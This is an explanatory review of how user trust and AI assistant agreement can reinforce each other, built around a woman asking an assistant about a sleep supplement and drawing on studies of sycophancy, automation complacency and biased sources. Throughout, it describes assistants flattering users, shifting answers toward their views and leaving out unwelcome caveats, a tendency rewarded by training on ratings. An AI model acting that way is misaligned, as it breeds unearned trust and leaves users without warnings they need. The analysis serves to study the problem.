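# Feedback loops between user reliance and AI assistant agreement

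## The feedback loop and the terms needed to describe it

A feedback loop is a process in which an effect acts back on its own cause. For example, a public-address system howls when the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. A similar loop may connect people with AI assistants, the chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. People tend to trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, and an assistant that learns from its users tends to agree with them more. Across millions of users, this could entrench beliefs, push opposed groups further apart, or draw everyone toward one opinion. It could also fade after one small cycle. The outcome depends largely on how strongly each part of the loop affects the next.

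Suppose a woman takes a supplement to sleep better and is 70% sure that it works. Every few days she asks an assistant whether to change the dose, what to make of a bad night, or whether the friend who calls it a placebo has a point. Research on the supplement is thin, so an honest answer about whether it works would be "possibly, a little".

### Four links

The loop starts when the assistant tells her that the supplement does seem to be helping. Agreement raises trust, so she thinks better of the assistant. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a user study in which participants trusted an assistant less when it was set up to be objective. They gave it an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline assistant, which already agreed with people rather readily.

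Trust then raises reliance. She takes the larger dose that the assistant suggested, where once she would have asked a pharmacist.

Reliance in turn reduces verification, which means checking an answer against another source or one's own work before using it. Lee and See described this pattern in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines. Operators may watch highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when the machine occasionally fails. Chatbot users do not visibly check much to begin with. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Transcripts do not show checks made outside the chat, so this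 figure misses some verification.

In the last link of the loop, the user influences the assistant. With nothing to contradict her, she grows more confident, so "Is the supplement working?" becomes "Since it's working, should I take it earlier?", and the assistant accepts the premise in its answer. She may also give the pleasant answers a thumbs-up. Her messages affect the next reply, and later ones too if the assistant keeps a memory of her. Her ratings affect replies only when the company pools them with other users' ratings to train a new version. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) points out that people rate answers that affirm them more highly. Training on ratings therefore rewards agreement, and OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. But one person's ratings hardly change a model,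 so her messages probably affect her own loop more than her ratings do.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar loop, which it calls the "trust trap". When an assistant fits its user closely, the user comes to trust it and use it heavily. Heavy use gives the assistant more influence, which ties the user to preferences the assistant learned earlier. Agreeableness makes the trap harder to notice because it hides the mismatch that would otherwise prompt a correction.

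### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. For an assistant that answers questions, trust is the user's expectation that the answers are right. Reliance is behaviour: acting on an answer, or giving it weight against one's own judgment. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on factors such as workload, available time and confidence in one's own ability. The supplement user may trust the assistant entirely but not follow its advice because the shop has run out. She may also rely on it without much trust at two in the morning, when there is nobody else to ask. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, found a similar pattern among students, who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more because social barriers made the experts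 harder to approach.

Some of the effect can therefore be lost at this point in the loop. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants had more trust in both the capability and the integrity of the more agreeable model. Perhaps only trust in capability affects behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recorded people's decisions before and after they talked with an assistant, and found that only trust in its competence predicted reliance. The association was modest, with a rise of one standard deviation in trust associated with a rise of about 0.21 standard deviations in reliance. That estimate comes from a single interaction, though, so it may not capture habits that form over many.

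Reliance can also be right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and distinguished over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. How often people go along with an assistant doesn't show whether they are over-relying, under-relying or using good judgment. Since nobody can yet mark the supplement answers right or wrong, over-reliance must also include accepting an answer without checking it when there was good reason to check.

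### Sycophancy and deserved agreement

If good trials showed that the supplement works, an assistant that agreed with her would be correct, not sycophantic. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to shift what it says toward what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence supports.

Researchers distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement in different ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the known correct answer. If a model agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5, the agreement is sycophantic; if the user said 6, it would be genuine. This works well for arithmetic but badly for questions about supplements. Shapira and colleagues instead use the evidence available when the model answers, since an unsupported claim can be true and good evidence can point to a false conclusion. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, require three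 conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer less well grounded, for instance by dropping a needed caveat or leaving a doubtful premise unchallenged. By this test, neither warmth nor agreement justified by evidence is sycophancy. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a sycophantic answer may even be accurate. The evidence standard is more useful for a question like hers, which has no known correct answer to check against.

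A changed answer is weak evidence of sycophancy by itself, because the user's message may include a good reason to change it. *BASIL* (2025) raises this objection to tests that count how often a model switches its answer after a user responds. Suppose a user believes a supplement helps her sleep. If she reports a sleep diary showing forty extra minutes a night in the weeks she took it, the assistant should become slightly more confident that it works. If she only says she feels sure, the assistant's confidence should hardly change. One could test for this by sending the same diary from a user who thinks the supplement is useless. The assistant is being sycophantic if its verdict changes to match the user's opinion.

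Less agreement is not always better, because some of what looks like resistance to flattery is a general tendency to reject suggestions, even from credible sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a user's suggested answer when those suggestions were right half the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were only 27% for Opus 5 but 98% for Sonnet 5.

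### How far a belief should move

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. The belief before the evidence is the prior and the belief afterwards is the posterior. The rule is easiest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The supplement user's prior of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose she consults an independent adviser who would say yes 80% of the time if the supplement works and 40% of the time if it does not. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her odds to 14 to 3, or 82%. A no would lower her probability to 44%. Given her prior, the chance of a yes is 68%, so her expected posterior is 0.68 × 82% + 0.32 × 44%, or 70%. In Bayesian reasoning the expected posterior always equals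 the prior, so she may know that her belief will move, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

An assistant that says yes because she leans toward yes would do so whether or not the supplement worked, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 70%. If she mistakes it for the independent adviser, her confidence rises to 82%, then 90%, then 95% over three conversations, although she has learned nothing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls this kind of update circular, since the user treats her own hypothesis repeated back to her as new data. This can happen even if she reasons correctly from her wrong assumption about where the answers come from. A less naive user would discount the second and third yes, so her confidence would rise more slowly.

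### Loop gain

Each link in the loop has a strength, which is the fraction of a change in one quantity that reaches the next. In an invented example, the strengths are 0.8 from agreement to trust, 0.6 from trust to reliance, and 0.5 from reliance to less checking. The last link, from less checking back to agreement, has a strength of 1, which is a generous assumption. The loop gain g is the product of the four strengths, 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.24.

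Say a company ships an update that makes its assistant 10 points more agreeable on some scale. One trip round the loop adds 2.4 points, the next 0.58, the next 0.14, and the total settles at about 13.2, or 1.3 times the original push. For any g from 0 up to but not including 1, the sum is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Because the strengths of the links multiply, one weak link keeps the gain of the whole loop low. If the last link passes on only half of what it receives, g falls to 0.12 and the total falls to 1.14 times the push.

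Climate scientists often use the same formula. *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato et al., 2008) works through an example. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. Fast feedbacks such as water vapour have a combined gain of about 0.6, which multiplies the warming by 2.5, to 3°C. Slow changes in ice cover add a gain of 0.2, which brings g to 0.8 and the warming to 6°C. Gains from separate loops therefore add up, and the same increase in g adds much more amplification when g is already high. An assistant might have one loop within the conversation, another through its memory of the user and a third through training. If each had a gain of 0.3, any one alone would amplify a push about 1.4 times, but all three together would amplify it tenfold.

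At a gain of 1 or more, each trip around the loop adds at least as much as the last, and the effect grows until something saturates. The formula 1/(1 − g) becomes inaccurate before the gain reaches 1. In *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) showed that it is a linear approximation, and that with nonlinear feedback the response stays finite even at a gain of 1. Beliefs and habits have limits too, since certainty cannot exceed 100% and checking cannot fall below zero.

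Strong loops can also reduce reliance. Lee and See point out that a small difference in the initial inclination to trust can lead one operator to switch the automation on, see it work and trust it more, while another stays with manual control and has little chance to learn what the automation can do. An assistant's users could divide in the same way, into people who rely on it heavily and people who hardly use it, even if neither group changes its mind about supplements.

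### Polarization, entrenchment and convergence

Polarization here means that groups which began on opposite sides of a question move further apart. Measuring it requires finding the distance between the groups' average positions at least twice. The word has many other uses. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) lists nine, any two of which can change independently. In one of them, coverage, a population becomes more polarized as its opinions occupy less of the possible range, so a country where everyone held the same view would score as highly polarized.

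That crowding is better described as convergence, meaning that people who began with different views move closer together, whether toward a true view or a false one. Convergence reduces the diversity of views, which can be measured, for example, by their average distance from the overall mean.

Entrenchment occurs when a person's belief becomes more certain and harder to change with evidence, whether or not it becomes more extreme. Researchers can measure it by asking people how sure they are, then showing them all the same contrary evidence and recording how much their beliefs change. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, offers a statistical test based on the rule that belief updates should not be predictable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes the test as a regression of each change in belief on the belief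 held beforehand. A slope of zero is consistent with rational updating, and a positive slope means that beliefs keep moving in the direction they already leaned.

Every user can become more entrenched while the gap between groups stays the same. Suppose believers estimate that the supplement adds 20 minutes of sleep and sceptics estimate that it adds none, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. In each conversation, the assistant repeats the user's estimate, and the user treats the repetition as new evidence that is as informative as the starting belief. After fifteen conversations, perhaps two months, nobody's estimate has moved, but each standard deviation has shrunk to 5 minutes. Then a trial reports a gain of 10 minutes, with a standard error of 10 minutes.

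| | Believers | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 20 ± 20 | 0 ± 20 | 20 |
| Estimate after fifteen conversations | 20 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 | 20 |
| After the trial, had it come at the start | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| After the trial, following fifteen conversations | 18 | 2 | 16 |

A survey of estimates taken just before the trial would find no polarization. The damage shows only when evidence arrives that should have brought the groups together. If the survey had instead asked people how sure they were that the supplement adds more than ten minutes, the same people would look sharply polarized, because growing certainty on opposite sides of a yes-or-no claim widens the gap between them. Believers would have gone from 69% to 98% and sceptics from 31% to 2%.

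If the assistant had instead told everyone "ten minutes" in all fifteen conversations, believers would have ended at 10.6 and sceptics at 9.4. The two groups would have almost agreed, and would have been just as certain as in the table, even if the supplement did nothing.

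## Why agreement makes people trust an assistant more

People who cannot check an assistant's answers can still compare them with what they already believe. If a person and an assistant are both usually right, they will tend to agree, because both will often reach the correct answer. Agreement is therefore some evidence of accuracy, and it can be sensible to trust an assistant more after it agrees, but this inference fails when the assistant has another reason to agree.

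### Judging the claim and the assistant together

The woman with the supplement is 70% sure that it works. Suppose she believes that every assistant is either reliable, giving the right answer 80% of the time, or random, giving it 50% of the time. She doesn't know which kind she is using, so she considers them equally likely. Then she asks whether the supplement works, and the assistant says yes.

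| Possibility | Before asking | Chance of a yes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement works, assistant reliable | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 |
| Supplement works, assistant random | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Supplement useless, assistant reliable | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Supplement useless, assistant random | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The products add up to 0.56, the overall chance of a yes. The yes raises her belief that the supplement works to (0.280 + 0.175) / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the sum of the two rows in which it works divided by the total. It also raises her trust in the assistant, calculated the same way from the two rows in which the assistant is reliable, to (0.280 + 0.030) / 0.56 = 0.55.

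A second yes raises her belief to 0.88 and her trust to 0.65. After five, they are 0.96 and 0.88, and after ten she is almost certain of both. If the first answer had been no, her belief would have fallen to 0.56 and her trust to 0.43. These figures apply when each answer has an independent chance of error. If the assistant makes the same mistake each time she asks the same question, its repeated answers give her less evidence.

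Her trust rises because, given what she believes, a reliable assistant has a 62% chance of saying yes and a random one only 50%. If she had been undecided about the supplement, both chances would have been 50%, and a yes would not have changed her trust. If she had been 95% sure, a single yes would have raised her trust to 0.61 and a single no would have cut it to 0.32. Agreement raises trust more when the user is more confident, which is partly why the second yes adds nearly twice as much trust as the first.

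If the assistant always says yes, its answers are not evidence, and her belief should have stayed at 0.70 however often she asked. She reasoned well from her assumptions, but she ended up nearly certain because she hadn't considered that the assistant might always agree. A user who suspects sycophancy can allow for that possibility and discount the answers.

The same inference works across many different questions. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for how often two independent judges agree on yes-or-no questions. If the user is right with probability p and the assistant with probability q, then

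agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

On yes-or-no questions, a user and an assistant agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate assistant on 62% of questions, and with one that guesses at random on 50%. She can therefore estimate the assistant's accuracy from how often it agrees with her.

A little sycophancy badly distorts a user's estimate of an assistant's accuracy when she bases it on how often they agree. Suppose an assistant guesses at random on yes-or-no questions but adopts the user's opinion often enough to agree with her 60% of the time. A user who knows she is right 70% of the time would estimate its accuracy at (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 75%. A user who knows she is right only 60% of the time would estimate it at 100%. People with poor judgement of a subject expect little agreement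 even from an excellent source, so a small amount of extra agreement raises their estimate more.

### Experiments with agreeing advisers

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people learn about advisers this way. They suggested that people use an agreement-in-confidence heuristic, in which an adviser gains or loses more trust when the person was already sure of the answer. In their task, two boxes of dots flashed on a screen for about a sixth of a second. Participants chose the box they thought had more dots, rated their confidence, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

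The heuristic worked when advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own. Across 46 people, advisers who were right 80% of the time earned higher competence ratings and had more influence than those who were right 60% of the time. Feedback made no detectable difference, but with 23 people in each group, a difference could easily have gone undetected.

A second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and within each pair one agreed with the participant on 80% of trials and the other on 60%. Without feedback, agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in competence ratings, while accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy accounted for about 20% and agreement for 6%. Even without feedback, accurate advisers had slightly more influence on participants' decisions, but agreement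 had a larger effect. Advisers who usually agreed kept their extra influence when they disagreed. If the same holds for a sycophantic assistant, trust earned by agreeing about the supplement could carry over to its advice on something else.

Participants in the feedback group heard a tone when they were wrong, but they still preferred the more agreeable of two equally accurate advisers. This preference is hard to explain in purely rational terms. Some of the effect of agreement seems to come from people simply liking advisers who agree with them.

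The third experiment tested the role of confidence. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed equally often overall. A "bias-sharing" adviser agreed more when the participant was sure, an "anti-bias" adviser agreed more when the participant was unsure, and the third adviser's agreement did not depend on confidence. Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, about one standard deviation above the adviser who ignored confidence. Its lead over the anti-bias adviser was about half that size and not statistically significant. With feedback the order reversed, and participants rated the anti-bias adviser a full standard deviation above the bias-sharing one. This preference is sensible because a second opinion is most useful to someone who is unsure.

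Rating an adviser highly is different from choosing to hear from them again. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* extends this work by letting people get to know two advisers and then choose which one to hear from. Some participants did the dots task without feedback. Others judged when historical events happened, and half of them got feedback while learning about the advisers.

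| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate over inaccurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| Agreeing over disagreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 81% |

Without feedback, people chose the agreeing adviser about three times in five over one that agreed with them only about half the time. With feedback, they no longer preferred the agreeing adviser. When choosing between an agreeable adviser and a more accurate one, people without feedback split evenly. In the dots version, about half of them had a clear preference, some for the agreeable adviser and others for the accurate one. With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 81% of the time. The dates experiments were small, and the 49% figure comes from only 14 people. Each adviser also stayed in the same place on the screen, which may have affected the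 choices.

Jaquiery also repeated the confidence experiment with 24 people. They chose the bias-sharing adviser 55% of the time, which could have been chance, and it influenced them no more than the anti-bias adviser did. So there is fairly good evidence that people prefer agreement when they have no feedback, but mixed evidence that they weight it by their own confidence. The even split also suggests that some people like to hear a different view. If users of AI assistants vary as much, agreement may strongly attract some of them and put others off.

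### Small biases and large differences in trust

People and assistants can both have biased judgement. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models what happens when people use slightly biased judgement to decide which sources are accurate.

In the model, a person faces a long series of unrelated factual questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. She never learns the true answers. On each question she has her own reasoning and a source's report. Her reasoning has accuracy a, its correlation with the truth, and bias b, its correlation with the answer that one political side favours. That answer is unrelated to the truth. The source's accuracy α and bias β are defined in the same way. She is sure that her own reasoning is unbiased.

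Over many questions she notices how strongly the source's reports correlate with her own conclusions. That correlation is aα + bβ. Because she takes b to be zero, she reads all of it as aα and divides by a to find the source's accuracy. Her trust therefore settles at

trust = α + bβ / a

The second term is her mistake. It grows with her bias and the source's, and it shrinks as her reasoning gets more accurate. In the invented example below, b is 0.15, so bias explains only about 2% of the variation in her conclusions.

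| Source | Accuracy α | Bias β | Trust if a = 0.2 | Trust if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Leans her way | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Leans the other way | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.23 | 0.13 |

If a person with a small bias reasons well about a set of questions, she trusts a neutral source most. If she reasons poorly, the same bias makes her prefer a partisan source on her side, even though it is less than half as accurate as the neutral one. She also comes to believe that the opposing source tends to report the opposite of the truth. A neighbour with the opposite bias would judge the two partisan sources the other way round, and the two neighbours would then also disagree about the world.

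Seeing more sources may not reduce disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues consider a market with a perfectly accurate neutral source and a biased source on each side. People with a very small bias who can follow only one source choose the neutral one, so they agree with each other. If they follow all three, they give extra weight to the one that leans their way until the mixture matches their own bias, so they disagree more. People with a somewhat larger bias would choose a partisan source if they could follow only one. The mixture is milder than that source, so they disagree less when they follow all three.

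People in the model can also become overconfident if they start out unsure how well they reason. A person may find that her reasoning agrees with both a source and a political side more than she expected. She has ruled out bias as the explanation, so she concludes that she reasons better than she thought.

All this is theoretical and depends on people being nearly blind to their own bias. Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that most people are, and their results still hold if people admit to a small bias. The model also assumes that people never find out they were wrong, though real people sometimes do. The supplement user may still come close to the model's conditions, because she wants the supplement to work and judges it by how she feels in the morning, which is a noisy measure. Unlike a biased newspaper, which suits only some of its readers, a sycophantic assistant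 leans toward each user, so the error in the formula always works in the assistant's favour.

### Why sources slant toward their audience

If people judge a source by how much it agrees with them, a source that wants to look accurate has a reason to agree. Gentzkow and Shapiro modeled this for news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers are rational and want accurate news, and outlets want a reputation for quality. Outlets still slant their reports toward what readers already believe, because a surprising report looks more like a mistake.

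The same incentive exists in the supplement example. Suppose the assistant's evidence points to no. If it answers no, the user's trust falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and if it answers yes, her trust rises to 0.55. A company that earns more when users trust its assistant would profit if it answered yes. But if a good trial later proves the supplement useless, her trust will be 0.62 if the assistant said no and 0.29 if it said yes. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slant on matters where the audience soon learns the truth. By that logic, an assistant has more to gain from agreeing about a supplement, a quarrel or a political question than about tomorrow's weather.

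The two models differ on competition. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, independent rivals can reduce slant because their reports help readers catch an outlet's errors. In the model by Gentzkow and colleagues, the audience never learns the truth, and competition can increase slant. A monopolist with equal numbers of readers on both sides does best by being neutral and accurate. In a crowded market, at least one outlet stays neutral, but others adopt the bias that one side or the other trusts most. The monopolist in this model has to publish the same report for everyone, but a personalized assistant can give each side a different answer, so even a single dominant assistant would have little need to stay neutral.

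### Trust in assistants that agree

The most direct test with an AI assistant is *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), which asked 1,000 people in the UK for their opinions on a political or social topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. Each person then spent three to five minutes discussing the topic with a version of GPT-5 randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The assistant also had either an outgoing or a reserved personality.

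People trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion. The more they had favoured the motion beforehand, the more they trusted an assistant that argued for it (correlation 0.29) and the less they trusted one that argued against it (−0.24). They also rated an assistant that agreed with them as more competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing the user's opinion mattered much more than sharing their personality, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

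The higher ratings for warmth suggest that people were doing more than inferring accuracy. Psychologists have long found that people like others who resemble them, and Eder and colleagues interpret their results this way. The two explanations are hard to separate on questions like taxing the rich, which have no agreed right answer. Showing people the assistant's track record should remove most of the effect if they are inferring accuracy, but some of it should remain if they simply like agreement. Some of it did remain in the dots experiment.

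The effect on trust was modest. With both opinion and personality taken into account, one standard deviation more agreement was associated with about 0.22 standard deviations more trust. *Personalized to Persuade* estimated the next link, from trust in competence to reliance, at about 0.21. Multiplying the two suggests that agreement raises reliance through trust by only about 0.05 standard deviations in a single conversation. This figure is rough because the studies measured trust differently, and repetition could make the effect larger. The assistant in Eder's study also held a fixed position. Participants might have responded differently to one that visibly shifted toward their view.

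People also trusted the agreeing assistant more and thought it was more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking with the opposing one. Only 3% of participants had started at the end of the opinion scale, so lack of room to move explains little of this difference. Regression to the mean could explain some of it, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between, which would look like persuasion by the opposing assistant. Still, people can evidently learn from an assistant they would rather not talk to, although they may stop using it.

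People may also take disagreement better from an AI than from a person. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four preregistered studies with 2,061 participants, who read messages that went against their opinions. They were more receptive when the message came from an AI than from a human, and they saw the AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them. This is compatible with Eder's result, because people can prefer an assistant that agrees with them and still be more open to disagreement from an assistant than from another person.

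An assistant's agreement could be more convincing when the assistant seems neutral, because someone who thinks she is getting an impartial view has no reason to discount it. Cheng (2025) points out that people often seek advice on personal conflicts because they hope for an outside opinion. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that users in that study found sycophantic answers more trustworthy.

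### When flattery lowers trust

Other experiments found that agreement can reduce trust. María Victoria Carro's *Flattering to Deceive*, from 2024, gave 100 participants either the standard ChatGPT or a version built to be sycophantic for a set of tasks. Participants could check the answers and decide whether to keep using the assistant. Those with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and showed less trust in their behaviour. *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 experiment by Sun and Wang with 224 participants, varied how friendly the assistant was and whether it adapted to the user's opinions. Adapting raised trust in a less friendly assistant and lowered trust in a friendly one. The difference seemed to depend on authenticity, as participants found agreement sincere from a less friendly assistant but ingratiating from a friendly one.

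These results fit the calculation for the supplement user. A yes should raise her trust only if she thinks a reliable assistant is more likely to say it than the other kinds she considers possible. If she considers that the assistant might be a flatterer, a yes is weaker evidence of reliability, and a long unbroken run of them counts against it. Anything that reminds her of this possibility should therefore weaken or reverse the effect of agreement on her trust. Lavish praise could do this. So could an assistant that says the evidence is thin and then tells her she is right when she objects, because she can see that it changed its answer in response to her objection rather than new evidence.

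Feedback matters just as much. In Carro's experiment people could check the answers, so they could catch sycophantic answers that were wrong. A programmer whose code fails to run after an assistant approved it will soon learn not to rely on that approval. Agreement should raise trust most reliably when users can't find out whether the answer is right, they already feel fairly sure, and the assistant agrees in a measured tone, with reasons and an occasional small correction. Conversations about the supplement could easily meet these conditions. An assistant trained to avoid obvious flattery, but still inclined to agree, might earn more undeserved trust than one that flatters obviously.

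## How trust reduces checking

Checking an answer takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the answer might be wrong, so someone who trusts an assistant has less reason to check it. Suppose the supplement user can ask a pharmacist about a dose in ten minutes, and would give up 100 minutes to avoid taking a wrong one. If the pharmacist always knows the right dose, the user should ask whenever she thinks the assistant has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. She therefore asks when she is 85% confident in the assistant's answer, but not when she is 92% confident.

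The rule works only if her trust is accurate. If she believes the assistant is right 92% of the time but it is right only 80% of the time, she never asks, though she should ask every time. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a machine's ability. Trust above the machine's ability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Trust can also be too coarse. It has low resolution when large differences in ability change it only slightly, and low specificity when a person trusts the whole machine because one of its functions works well. For example, a user's trust has low specificity if she believes an assistant about supplements because it corrects her emails well.

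### Automation complacency

Much of the research on people failing to check automated systems comes from cockpits and control rooms. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene before the ship ran aground. Researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less closely than they should.

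Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated reduced checking in the laboratory in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either low or high, and switched between the low and high shares every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

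In this experiment, therefore, people became complacent only when the machine performed consistently and they had something else to do. That fits an explanation based on attention, since busy people look away from whatever seems to be running as usual. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also give attention the central role. They found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for other information, affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

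Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as the supplement user would if she took too large a dose on the assistant's recommendation. She makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine did not alert her. For example, if the assistant never mentions that the supplement interacts badly with a medicine she takes, she may never think to ask. Errors of omission are harder to catch by checking, because she can compare a recommended dose with the packet but has nothing to look up when a warning is missing. A sycophantic assistant could cause many errors of omission by leaving out unwelcome caveats.

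How much people check a machine probably depends more on their trust in that particular machine, and on how busy they are, than on a trusting personality. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation in general. When the automation had constant reliability, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

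### Fewer checks, fewer corrections

A user mostly learns that an answer was wrong by checking it, so a user who checks less finds fewer errors that would prompt her to check more. Suppose an assistant gets about 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a check always reveals the error. If the user checks half of the answers at random, she will find about 10 errors and accept the other 10. If she checks a tenth, she will find about 2 and accept about 18.

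How checking less affects a user's trust depends on how she counts the answers she did not check. If she leaves them out, she will find errors in about 20% of the answers she checks, however many she checks, and checking less only makes her learn more slowly. If she starts out 90% confident in the assistant, as firmly as if she had already seen it get nine out of ten answers right, checking half of the next 100 answers should lower her trust to about 82%, and checking a tenth should lower it to 85%. Luck also matters more with fewer checks. The chance of finding no errors is 11% with ten checks and about 1 in 70,000 with fifty.

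But she may count every answer that caused no trouble as correct. In the next example she does this, and she checks the same share of answers as she expects to be wrong, which is half at first.

| Batch of 100 answers | Checked | Errors found | Errors missed | Error rate she infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 18 | 2% |
| Third | 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.4% |

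After three batches, the user has almost stopped checking and thinks the assistant is nearly perfect, although its error rate has not changed. If she had counted only the answers she checked, she would have settled on an estimate of 20% and kept checking a fifth of the answers indefinitely.

A user who counts errors carefully can still underestimate the error rate if she mostly checks answers that surprise her. A sycophantic assistant's errors tend to match what she already thinks, so they surprise her least. Suppose 50 of 100 answers agree with her and contain 16 errors, while the other 50 disagree with her and contain 4. She checks a tenth of the answers that agree and half of those that disagree. In these 30 checks she finds 3.6 errors on average, where she would have found 6 by checking at random, so she infers an error rate of 12% when the true rate is 20%.

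### When a visible error destroys trust

Trust can also collapse, and people may then ignore accurate recommendations or stop using a system altogether. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when the advice is better than one's own judgement. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

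Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. A user who is 90% confident in an assistant, based on ten answers, should drop to 82% after one wrong answer, while one more right answer should raise her only to 91%. Errors weigh more than successes when trust is high because they are more surprising. Algorithm aversion is a drop in trust larger than the error justifies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, note that a few visible errors can be enough to cause it. They also cite work by Richardson and colleagues on a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

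How long a loss of trust lasts depends on the fault. According to Lee and See, trust falls after a temporary failure and then recovers. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. Each failure has its largest effect on trust immediately, followed by a smaller effect that fades exponentially. Trust often doesn't recover fully, perhaps because people who have gone back to doing the job by hand can't see that the machine has improved.

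Algorithm aversion could stop the loop between trust and agreement. A user who trusts an assistant too much may start checking again or leave after one blatant mistake, but only if she notices it. Some errors in open-ended advice soon become obvious, such as code that crashes or directions to a restaurant that closed last year. Others are easy to find, but only if somebody checks. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have revealed this, but the fluent text gave the lawyers little reason to do so.

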